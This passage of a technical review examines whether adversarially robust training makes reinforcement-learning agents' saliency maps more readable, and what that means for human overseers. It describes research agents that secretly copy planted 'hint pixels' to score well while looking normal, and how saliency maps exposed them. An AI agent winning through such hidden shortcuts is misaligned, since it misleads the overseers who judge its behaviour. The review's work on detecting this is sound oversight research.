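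Bertoin and colleagues tested their agents on five simulated control tasks, replacing the plain training background with video and removing the ground and shadows. The average return was 126 for the basic algorithm, 362 with the first loss, 375 with the second and 747 with both. The best competing method reached 468. In one example, their agents' saliency maps also stayed on the controlled body, while other agents' maps spread into the background. The study shows that training on saliency can help an agent ignore distractions, but the researchers did not measure robustness to adversarial perturbations or how well people understood the maps.

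### Smoother policies for robots

Researchers in robotics also penalize policy gradients, usually to stop robots from jittering or overreacting to noisy sensors. *RobustVLA* (2025) trains robot policies that follow written instructions, and penalizes the gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the observation. This penalty applies equally to every input, unlike Xing and colleagues' penalty. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) warns that too much smoothing of this general kind impairs task performance, since a network also needs to react to inputs that matter.

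Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, penalized the whole table of derivatives of a policy's actions with respect to the character's state. To make this cheap, they used a network that outputs a matrix $K_t$ and an offset $k_t$ for each moment of a reference motion, and then computed the action as

$$a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + \hat a_t$$

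where $s_t$ contains quantities such as joint angles and velocities, and $\hat a_t$ is the pose from the reference motion. The policy learned backflips and parkour in simulation and controlled a real four-legged robot.

The aim was smooth movement, but the design happens to avoid two of the problems with Xing and colleagues' maps. The derivative of the action with respect to the state, $K_t$, gives the response to large changes as well as tiny ones. It therefore fully describes how the action depends on the state at that moment, with no steep response hidden just beyond the current state. Each entry also has a plain meaning, such as how far the target angle of the knee moves for each degree of error at the hip. However, there are many entries and they change throughout the motion, so a person might still struggle to predict what the robot will do. An agent that sees only pixels would first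 need something to convert them into quantities such as joint angles.

### From robustness back to readability

Even if every gain that Xing and colleagues measured is real, their results don't show that robust training makes an agent readable. They specified which pixels should have small gradients in the student. Robust training doesn't specify this, and it can produce a pattern like the regular grid in Korkmaz's robust Freeway agent. Even for classifiers, Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that adversarial training adds robustness without adding interpretability, but they acknowledged that they would need a larger human study to confirm it. Tsipras and colleagues later found recognizable gradients in adversarially trained classifiers, which is evidence against that suspicion.

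Xing and colleagues' setup could test this for agents with one change. The student would still learn from the teacher, but Zhang and colleagues' robustness penalty would replace the gradient penalty, so nothing in its training would specify which pixels should matter. A second student would learn by distillation alone. Both could train on the same recording of the teacher's play. If only the robust student's gradients concentrated on the ball and paddle, robustness would be the likely cause. Blur maps of both students could then show whether the gradients reflect which parts of the image each student uses.

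## What robust training costs in performance

Robust training could make agents easier to interpret, but few people would use it if it also made them much worse at their tasks. Robust classifiers are usually less accurate than standard ones on clean images, and some robust agents earn less than half of a standard agent's natural return. Whether a robust agent can be both easy to interpret and good at its task depends on what causes these losses.

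### A problem that forces a choice

Tsipras and colleagues proved that in some classification problems no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In their example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, usually equals the label, while each of $d$ weak features leans only slightly toward it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

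With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. To do better, a classifier has to use the weak features, because nothing else indicates when the strong one is wrong.

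Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, but it can move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features then look as they would for the opposite label, so a classifier that averages them is right only 0.1% of the time.

The same attack limits every other accurate classifier. Let $\beta$ be how often a classifier follows the strong feature when the weak ones point the other way, and let $\alpha$ be how often it goes against both when they agree. On clean data the two conflict only when the strong feature is wrong. Under attack they conflict whenever the strong feature is right. So

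$$\text{clean error} = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} \le (1-p)\,\alpha + p\,\beta \le \frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error}$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. The 19% limit arises because a classifier with a 1% error rate can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts, which make up 5% of clean data. Under attack, conflicts make up 95% of the data, and a fifth of that is 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

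The bound holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly, so more training data would not help. A weaker attack would help. At $\epsilon = 0.015$, the expected value of the weak features' average is still 1.5 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the correct sign 93% of the time.

As with the faint background pixels of the linear classifier, robust training leaves one feature to interpret instead of 10,000, but it lowers accuracy by about five percentage points.

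Adversarial training lowers accuracy on photographs more as the attack gets stronger. Tsipras and colleagues trained a standard CIFAR-10 network that was 92.2% accurate. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. On handwritten digits, adversarial training with a limit of 0.1 did not lower accuracy. When training images were scarce, it improved accuracy on the digits, probably because the altered images acted as extra training data.

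### Real images are farther apart

The two classes in the example overlap, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes do not, and that the tradeoff is therefore not inherent. They measured how far each image is from the nearest image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. Among CIFAR-10 training images, the smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual attack bound of 0.031. For photographs of house numbers, it was 0.094, three times the bound, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

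If every image of one class is at least $2r$ away from every image of the other, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that also withstands any attack smaller than $r$. It takes the sign of

$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x,\mathcal X^-) - \text{dist}(x,\mathcal X^+)}{2r}$$

where $\mathcal X^+$ and $\mathcal X^-$ contain all possible images of the two classes. Before an attack, a dog photograph is at distance 0 from the dogs and at least $2r$ from the cats. An attack smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from the dogs and more than $r$ from the cats, so the answer stays the same.

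This classifier needs every possible image of each class, but a training set contains only a sample. A new photograph of a dog could be far from every cat in the training set and even farther from every dog. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) generalizes this point with a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm learns to classify clean data perfectly, but learning to be robust takes more data.

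Yang and colleagues saw this difficulty in their experiments. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 93% accurate under attack on its training images but only 44% accurate under attack on new ones. Without an attack, its accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on new ones, compared with 93.8% on new images for a standard network. The robust network could fit the training data but generalized poorly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved generalization. Combined with TRADES, a related robust training method, it raised accuracy on images of house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1% without an attack and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. The best standard network reached 96.7% without an attack, so dropout recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

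Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists for some benchmark, current networks may get their accuracy from non-robust features and lose accuracy when robust training removes those features.

The distance-based classifier also shows that a model can be accurate and robust without being interpretable. Its distance between two images depends only on the pixel where they differ most. A version built from a finite set of images would typically have a gradient with at most two nonzero pixels, which would reveal almost nothing about how dogs differ from cats.

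### Is there a best policy under attack?

Agents face a further problem, because a policy that does well from one state under attack may do badly from another. Zhang and colleagues used this to show that a best policy under attack may not exist. Their example has three states in a circle and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying earns one point in states 2 and 3 and nothing in state 1. Moving earns one point from state 1 and nothing from the others. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point at every step is worth 100 in total. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states, regardless of its true state.

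| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best ordinary policy, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The best ordinary policy moves out of state 1 and then stays where it is. The adversary defeats it by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is anywhere else. To earn 100 from state 2 under attack, a policy has to stay no matter what it sees. But that policy earns nothing from state 1, where choosing at random earns 50, so no policy is best from all three states under attack.

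The last three policies in the table lose no performance under attack because they ignore their observations, like a CoinRun agent that always repeats one action. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that agents with incomplete observations usually need policies that use past observations. Memory might therefore help an agent under attack, but it would make the agent's policy harder to explain from a single frame.

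*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that the ideal robust agent and the ideal ordinary agent are the same, but it assumes that no allowed perturbation changes which action is best. This assumption is false in the three-state example, where the adversary can show state 2 in place of state 1. When the assumption is true, the best ordinary policy takes the same action on the false observation as on the true one, so an attack doesn't reduce its reward. No policy can get more reward than the best ordinary policy gets without an attack, so none can do better than it under attack either.

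How often the assumption fails is less certain. The 2024 work proves that exceptions occur only close to states where two actions tie for best or where the Q-values jump. It estimates that they make up around $\epsilon^d$ of all states, a tiny fraction, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) likewise puts the measure of the exceptional states close to zero in complex tasks.

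When Q-values vary continuously, the best action can change from "up" to "down" only by passing through a tie, so the ties form surfaces between regions rather than the isolated points that would make the estimate right. The volume within $\epsilon$ of a surface shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$, so the exceptions may be more common than the estimate suggests. They are often harmless, though, because both actions are worth about the same near a tie. Atari screens suit the assumption better, since real screens that require different actions are usually much farther apart than the attack bound, as Yang and colleagues found for photographs.

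Trained agents are easy to attack even if the ideal ordinary policy is already robust. The 2024 work attributes this to the way training measures error. Ordinary Q-learning keeps the average error of the Q-values small, which still allows large errors in very narrow regions. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the wrong action in a strip of width 0.0001 at every hundredth. It is wrong in only 1% of states, so its natural return may barely fall. But every state is within 0.005 of such a strip, so an attacker who can shift the observation by that much can always make the agent pick the wrong action. Keeping the largest error small rules out these strips.

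On this account, robust training should remove mistakes without reducing the agent's skill. If the scattered mistakes also make a standard agent's gradients noisy, robust training would make the gradients easier to read with no loss of performance, but the 2024 work did not examine gradients to test this.

### Simulated walkers

Results in practice have been worse. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared standard and robust training on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each task has a different simulated robot: Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. The agents observe quantities such as joint angles and velocities instead of images, and an attack can change each quantity by at most 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the task.

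Standard training looks for the policy with the highest natural return. The most direct robust alternative looks for the policy with the highest return against its own strongest adversary:

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi} \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \max_\pi \min_\nu V^{\pi\circ\nu}$$

Here $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy acting on the observations that adversary $\nu$ shows it. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median. Each cell below gives the natural return, then the lowest return under any of six attacks. The third column is for Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes in the action probabilities, and the last is for Li and colleagues' new method.

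| Task | Standard | Zhang penalty | Strongest adversary | Bilevel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 3518 / 1286 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 4875 / 997 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 4780 / 1443 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 5367 / 2355 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 |

Training against the strongest adversary cut the natural return by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d (55% by the rounded figures in the table), 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. However, the worst-case return on Ant rose from −3107 to 1648, almost as high as the robust agent's reduced natural return.

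Li and colleagues attribute the loss in performance to where training stops. Both kinds of training adjust the policy in small steps until no small change improves the objective, but the resulting policy may not be the best overall. The strongest adversary lowers the return a lot for fragile policies and only a little for robust ones. Robust policies therefore become local peaks, separated by fragile policies with lower returns, and training that only takes steps that improve the return gets stuck on a low peak.

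They showed this in a small problem with two states and two actions, where about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor stopping point. They also constructed a problem in which the robust policies form two regions that touch at a single policy, so a search that stays robust has to pass through that policy to get from one region to the other. These examples prove that the trap can exist, but not that it caused the performance losses on the walkers.

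The walkers can have both a high natural return and robustness, and the strongest evidence is in the last column of the table. The bilevel method faced the same attacks within the same bounds and kept at least 93% of the standard agent's natural return on every task, with a higher worst-case return than training against the strongest adversary. Training against the strongest adversary therefore failed to find a policy that does well on both measures, even though one exists. Without this evidence, a conflict between the two would be a plausible explanation, because the reassuring theory assumes that perturbations leave the best action unchanged. A walker's motor commands vary continuously, and the best command usually shifts a little whenever the joint angles do.

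The bilevel method replaces the strongest adversary with one that changes the agent's behavior as much as possible:

$$\nu^{\diamond}(s) = \arg\max_{\hat s}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big)$$

The policy then learns to earn a high return despite this adversary. Some large changes in behavior do little harm, so the objective falls less steeply between good policies. On its own, the bilevel method achieved a natural return 75% to 156% higher than training against the strongest adversary, depending on the task. The version in the table also mixes in ordinary training. Adding ordinary training to the strongest-adversary method also restored most of the natural return, but on Ant its worst-case return was 1185, compared with 2825 for the bilevel method.

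The older penalty also did well on natural return, so losses of 32% to 72% are not typical of robust training. In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty raised the natural return on Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 observed quantities, from 5271 to 6624, and the lowest return under attack from 884 to 6074. They suggested that a robust objective can help on hard tasks even without an adversary.

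Attacking the agent during training, a cruder approach, did far worse. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a Hopper agent during half of its training steps, its natural return dropped from 3168 to 174. Attacking every step lowered it to 6. Its return under attack was no better than a standard agent's. The penalty avoids this because the agent keeps acting on true observations during training, so it still experiences successful walking.

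Nie and colleagues found a related conflict for a different kind of attack, one that changes the agent's actions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025), each update combines a gradient for natural return, $g_1$, with a gradient for return under attack, $g_2$. The two sometimes point in opposing directions. When they do, the method removes from each the part that works against the other:

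$$g_1 \;\leftarrow\; g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2$$

and does the same for $g_2$. Nie and colleagues report that this kind of training improves robustness while maintaining natural performance. But resisting changes to actions puts no direct limit on how sensitive a policy is to its observations, so there is little reason to expect clearer gradients from it.

### How far to trust the robust returns

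Natural return is easy to measure, but an estimate of robust return is only as reliable as the attacks used to produce it. Under five of the six attacks that Li and colleagues used, the lowest return for the Zhang penalty on Walker2d was 2775. The sixth, which trains an adversary to find harmful directions, reduced the return to 997.

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings that produce the strongest learned attacker against one agent often fail against another. A method can therefore look more robust than it is if nobody has tuned an attacker against it. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier work.

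Their own method, Advis, also tries to avoid the cost of training under attack. The agent plays normally, and the algorithm estimates how it would have done against an adversary by reweighting the recorded episodes:

$$\hat J = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(\prod_{t}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)R(\tau_i)$$

Here $R(\tau_i)$ is the return of episode $i$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that played it, and $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ approximates how that policy would act under the worst perturbations. If an attack would have halved the probability of each of three actions, the episode counts for an eighth as much. Over long episodes, multiplying these ratios together easily gives a weight that is almost zero or enormous, so Andam and colleagues use short stretches of play and increase the attack bound gradually. They report better worst-case performance than earlier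 methods on MuJoCo tasks, without extra play or extra networks. A policy can have a high estimated return under attack without being any simpler to explain.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Simulated walkers are easy to retrain after a failure, but a physical robot has to work in places its designers did not foresee. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a robot that follows a person about one meter away. One network watches a camera for gestures that switch the robot on or off, and another turns laser range finder scans into motor commands. Both networks learned from labeled examples, so this is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, but the robot's errors still affect what it observes next.

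They distinguished three patterns of error:

- A transient error is a wrong output for one input whose close neighbors all get correct outputs, such as a sudden jerk of the wheels.
- A systematic error affects every input, such as a constant pull to one side.
- A conditional error affects one region of inputs, so the robot might fail only near walls.

A robot that is always slightly off may be usable, while one that is nearly always right could still crash at the same corner every day. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

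Lechner and colleagues generalized adversarial training to guarantee a low worst-case error within chosen "safety domains", such as all scans that show an obstacle close ahead. They proved that such training tends to cause conditional errors, because the expected error outside the domains is at least as high as the error inside them. The proof assumes much of this conclusion, since it requires the guaranteed error to be no larger than the overall training loss. The risk is still real, because a network that uses its limited capacity to meet a guarantee in one region has less left for the others.

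In the real-world tests, the normally trained networks drove the robot best, even though an adversarial pattern could make it crash. The networks with guarantees were immune to those patterns but drove significantly worse. The strictness of the guarantee mattered more than any other factor.

A year later, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) checked whether better methods had changed this. They trained 456 models for three tasks: driving a car, navigating a mobile robot and recognizing gestures. For the driving task, networks learned to predict the road's curvature from a human driver's recordings and then steered a simulated car. Training used attack bounds from 0 to 8 steps per pixel on the usual 0-to-255 scale. They counted how often the car left the road in 100 runs each in summer and winter, which the training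 data included, and in fall and at night, which it did not.

A convolutional network with 7.7 million weights and a vision transformer both performed better under strong adversarial training than a convolutional network with 440,000 weights. Smoother activation functions, which had helped on image benchmarks, made the driving worse. With the larger attack bounds, no network drove safely even in summer and winter, and no adversarially trained network drove safely in fall or at night. Similarly, Korkmaz's Atari agents were robust to tiny pixel changes but not to a brighter screen.

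Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Elsewhere they use "order of magnitude" for a narrower comparison, between the accuracy lost to adversarial training and the single-digit improvements from newer methods. Either way, whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much a user values it. A delivery robot that nobody attacks gains little from robustness, so any loss of driving skill would not be worth it.

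### Which losses a readable agent has to accept

A drop in natural return can have three causes, and only one of them means that a readable robust agent must be weaker.

The loss may be inherent in the data if features that an attacker can reverse contain information available nowhere else, as the weak features do in Tsipras and colleagues' example. No algorithm or amount of data can then recover the lost accuracy at the same attack bound. If people can't make sense of those features either, they have to choose between an agent they can follow and one that performs better. This trade-off should matter less in Pong, where the ball and paddles are plainly visible and Zhang and colleagues' robust agent kept a perfect score. It could matter more in tasks where the useful evidence is faint, such as reading a noisy sensor.

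The loss may instead come from optimization, as most of it apparently did on the walkers. In that case a better search finds a policy that is both strong and robust, and robustness gives no reason to expect a readable agent to be weak. The bilevel method may still have recovered its return by using observations that the harsher training had taught the agent to ignore, but none of the walker studies examined this. Researchers could test it by comparing how the motor commands of the standard and bilevel Walker2d agents depend on each joint angle. These two agents have almost the same natural return, 4662 and 4732, so neither policy should look simpler only because it does less. The strongest-adversary Walker2d agent might look simpler for that reason, since it earned 2095.

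The remaining cause of lost performance is a badly chosen perturbation set. The bound can be so wide that the allowed changes hide what the agent needs to know, as in the three-state example, or the set can include changes that never occur and omit ones that do. The driving networks seem to have had both problems at the larger bounds, since they crashed in summer and at night. Choosing a different set can reduce this loss. A simple check is to repeat training with a range of bounds and see where the natural return starts to fall.

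The best bound for readability may also be lower than the best one for security. Srinivas and colleagues found that classifiers' gradients looked most sensible at an intermediate level of robustness. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 2/255 lowered the accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' network by 2.6 percentage points, while 8/255 lowered it by 12.6. If agents behave similarly, mild robust training could provide most of the gain in readability with a small part of the loss in performance. Testing this would require training agents at several bounds, then measuring each agent's natural return and how well people understand it, for example by asking them to predict its next action.

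## What an overseer gains and loses

A person supervising an agent has to decide whether to deploy it, when to take over from it and what to fix. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability by its effect on decisions like these. It defines an insight as actionable if the insight leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability research. By that standard, a cleaner gradient is worth having only if it changes what the overseer does.

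Most tests of agents' saliency maps used agents with standard training. These tests show what an overseer could do with readable maps, but not whether robust training would produce them.

### Spotting an agent that wins for the wrong reasons

Greydanus and colleagues built agents with a known flaw to see whether people could find it. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, which encoded the move a strong expert agent was most likely to make. The flawed agents learned to copy the expert from these frames, so they could choose moves from the hints alone. Control agents learned from frames with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. All the agents scored at or above human level on average, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. Blur-based saliency maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games.

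Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a flawed agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Flawed agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The maps raised the number of correct answers from 11 to 18 out of 31. With the maps, 67.7% of the students also identified the hint pixels as the flawed agent's main source of information. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice, but the students' comments suggest that the maps caused the improvement, since those who switched generally mentioned the "green dots". Thirteen students still did not choose the right agent, although the flaw was unusually easy to see because the hints were always in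 the same place and had nothing to do with the game.

Robust training would probably not remove this flaw, because a small perturbation can't hide a visible hint pixel, just as it can't hide a bright watermark. An overseer would need a good map of the robust agent as much as of a non-robust one.

The maps also helped the researchers understand a weak agent. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent did not seem to track the ghosts it was supposed to avoid, so they checked the rewards and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

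### Testing the explanation

An overseer usually doesn't know the flaw in advance and has to guess why a saliency map highlights something. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers rarely check such guesses. The 11 papers they reviewed contained 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further evidence.

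"Exploratory Not Explanatory" proposes stating each claim drawn from a saliency map in a form that an experiment can contradict. The claim should say that certain objects are salient because the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behavior. The paper tests three such claims in versions of Atari games that allow changes to the game's state instead of just its pixels.

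The first claim was about Breakout, where strong agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball through it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it has, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it appears. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, saliency on the tunnel fell when the bricks moved one way and rose when they moved the other. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not produce a mirrored map either.

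The second claim was that an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, might be using the displayed score to keep its place in a memorized route. The score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent relied on it. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, but saliency on the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but an overseer could not have used it to predict how much a false score would reduce the agent's reward.

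The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. Enemies close to the player looked more salient to the researchers, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies closer or farther away barely changed their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but not for explaining it. In 2025, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described the use of these maps on agents as mainly exploratory.

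The tunnel map may have been accurate even though the explanation was wrong. An agent that had memorized what to do when bricks are missing from one part of the wall would respond differently to a tunnel elsewhere. Robust training would not correct this memorization, because moving bricks, like shifting the Pong screen, changes the input far more than the training bound allows. But it might make the map tidier, which would make the wrong explanation more convincing.

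### Finding bugs that the score hides

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) compared six gradient-based methods on standard agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients were too noisy to be of much use for debugging, the problem that robust training might solve. But Guided Backpropagation produced clear, steady maps for the same agents, so finding bugs may not require retraining.

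The maps exposed faults that did not show in the score. One Seaquest agent scored more than 3,000 points, about as many as a comparable agent, although Rosynski and colleagues had made two programming mistakes in connecting its network's layers. The network had separate branches for state values and action advantages, and the researchers found the mistakes after seeing strong but chaotic gradients in the value branch. Another method showed recognizable features after 325 episodes of training, whereas learning was not visible in the rewards until about episode 1,500. An overseer could use such maps to spot a broken training run and stop it early.

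A different Seaquest agent earned a high reward by staying at one depth and shooting at whatever appeared to its left or right. Its maps highlighted fish at other depths only faintly. Rosynski and colleagues expected the agent to do badly if the fish behaved differently, but they did not test this by changing the game as Atrey and colleagues did.

None of the methods showed why an agent chose a particular action. Rosynski and colleagues had hoped that Grad-CAM, which makes a separate map for each action, would emphasize the fish that the agent was about to approach or avoid, but no fish stood out. They judged all the maps by eye.

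### Nineteen frames late

Someone debugging recorded play can wait for a slow map, but someone supervising a moving car can't. In the driving simulator used by Xing and colleagues, the agent receives a new frame every 0.05 seconds. On their graphics card, a blur-based map took 0.97 seconds to compute and a gradient map took 0.0021 seconds:

$$\frac{0.97}{0.05} \approx 19.4 \text{ frames}, \qquad \frac{0.0021}{0.05} \approx 0.04 \text{ frames}$$

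The blur-based map therefore arrives about nineteen frames late. A car traveling at 30 meters per second moves 29 meters in that time. In Xing and colleagues' examples, the highlights trailed the vehicles they were supposed to mark. A computer making one map at a time could also map only about one frame in twenty.

Readable gradients would therefore be valuable for live supervision, but Xing and colleagues trained their agent specifically to produce them. The original agent's gradient maps mostly highlighted the center of the image. If robust driving agents resemble Korkmaz's robust Atari agents, their gradient maps would be sparse and fast to compute but still hard to understand.

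An overseer could also get a map in time by using Guided Backpropagation, which is fast too, or by adding hardware to process the blurred copies of a frame in parallel.

A person could not study twenty maps a second. It might be more practical to have software monitor them and raise an alarm when, for example, the agent's sensitivity to the car ahead suddenly drops. The maps would need to be faithful and quick to compute, but they would not have to look sensible to people.

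### What one frame leaves out

Even an accurate map of one frame may be little help in predicting what the agent will do next. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. For one of Rosynski and colleagues' agents, the map of the value branch highlighted the oxygen bar, so the network had apparently learned that low oxygen means the game will soon end. An overseer who saw the highlighted bar might have expected the agent to surface, but it had never learned to.

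A map can also miss information held in an agent's memory. Greydanus and colleagues' agents carried information from frame to frame, but the researchers blurred only the current frame. In Pong, while the agent was setting up a winning shot, the map highlighted its paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. But an agent that remembered the ball's path from earlier frames could have produced the same map.

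To study memory directly, researchers reduced the strength of the memory signal in Pong and Breakout agents by 1%. The agents' action probabilities changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, but the researchers warned that the agents might be sensitive to any change at that moment.

Small errors can also build up over an episode. A walking robot that misjudges its height slightly may take only a slightly worse step, so a map of that moment would cause little concern. After a hundred such steps, the robot may be unable to recover.

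### Error tolerances as an explanation

*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) explains an agent by estimating how wrong each of its sensor readings can be before its performance suffers too much. In the paper's first test, a standard agent controlling the one-legged Hopper earned an average reward of 3,548. Adding 0.4 to the torso's angle changed the reward to 3,584, but adding 0.4 to the torso's angular velocity reduced it to 415. These numbers are easy to understand, although whether 0.4 is a large error depends on how each reading is scaled.

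Robust training usually applies the same bound to every reading in every state. Chen and colleagues instead gave each reading $i$ its own tolerance $r_i(s)$, which depends on the state $s$, since a robot that is about to fall can tolerate less error than one standing firmly. They looked for the widest tolerances that keep the loss of return within a chosen limit $\beta$:

$$\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_i r_i(s)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup_{\nu}\big[J(\pi)-J(\pi_\nu)\big]\le\beta$$

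Here $J(\pi)$ is the agent's expected discounted return, and $J(\pi_\nu)$ is its return when an adversary $\nu$ changes each reading by up to its tolerance. The average is over $d^\pi$, the states the agent normally visits.

This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they derived an approximate answer:

$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_{ii}(s)}$$

The gradient $g_i$ measures how much a small change in reading $i$ improves or worsens the agent's action. $M_{ii}$ grows with how much larger errors would change the action or its quality, and $\kappa$ is a constant that rises with $\beta$. A reading with a steep gradient therefore gets a tight tolerance. Like a saliency map, the method starts from a kind of input gradient, but it expresses the result as an amount of sensor error. An overseer who knows that the height sensor is less accurate than its tolerance can replace the sensor or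 keep the robot away from situations where height matters most.

Chen and colleagues tested four training methods on three simulated robots, with four values of $\beta$. On Hopper, agents trained with a version of Zhang and colleagues' robustness penalty had the widest tolerances for nearly every reading. Robustness makes the explanation more reassuring in this case, but not necessarily more informative. If every tolerance is wide, the overseer learns that the agent can withstand errors but less about which readings it uses.

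The tolerances are estimates, not guarantees. In 37 of the 48 tests, the greatest loss under four kinds of attack stayed within the tolerance $\beta$. In one of the failures, a Hopper agent with a tolerance of 40 lost 128 of its 258 points of discounted return.

The approximation evaluates errors in states that the undisturbed agent visits, but a disturbed agent drifts into other states. Chen and colleagues compensated by penalizing changes in the agent's action probabilities. With a limit of 20, the standard agent on HalfCheetah lost 17 points when the penalty was used and 285 when it wasn't. Drift probably explains part of the difference, but removing the penalty also widens the tolerances.

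Discounting also hides some of the harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its full value. In one Hopper test with a limit of 40, the robust agents lost 12% of their discounted return, but their total reward fell by 63%, from 3,203 to 1,198. Most of the loss must have come late in the episodes. An overseer who cares about whole episodes would need a limit on total or average reward, and Chen and colleagues suggest extending the method to average reward.

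The researchers call the tolerances interpretable because each one refers to a physical quantity and a stated loss, but they did not test whether people could use them. The method would also be harder to apply to agents whose only input is pixels, since a tolerance for one pixel means little to a person.

### Whether explanations stay stable

Successive frames of a game or a drive are usually almost identical. If their saliency maps differ greatly, an overseer can't tell whether the agent has changed its behavior or the maps are just unstable. Evidence on whether robust training helps comes from image classifiers.

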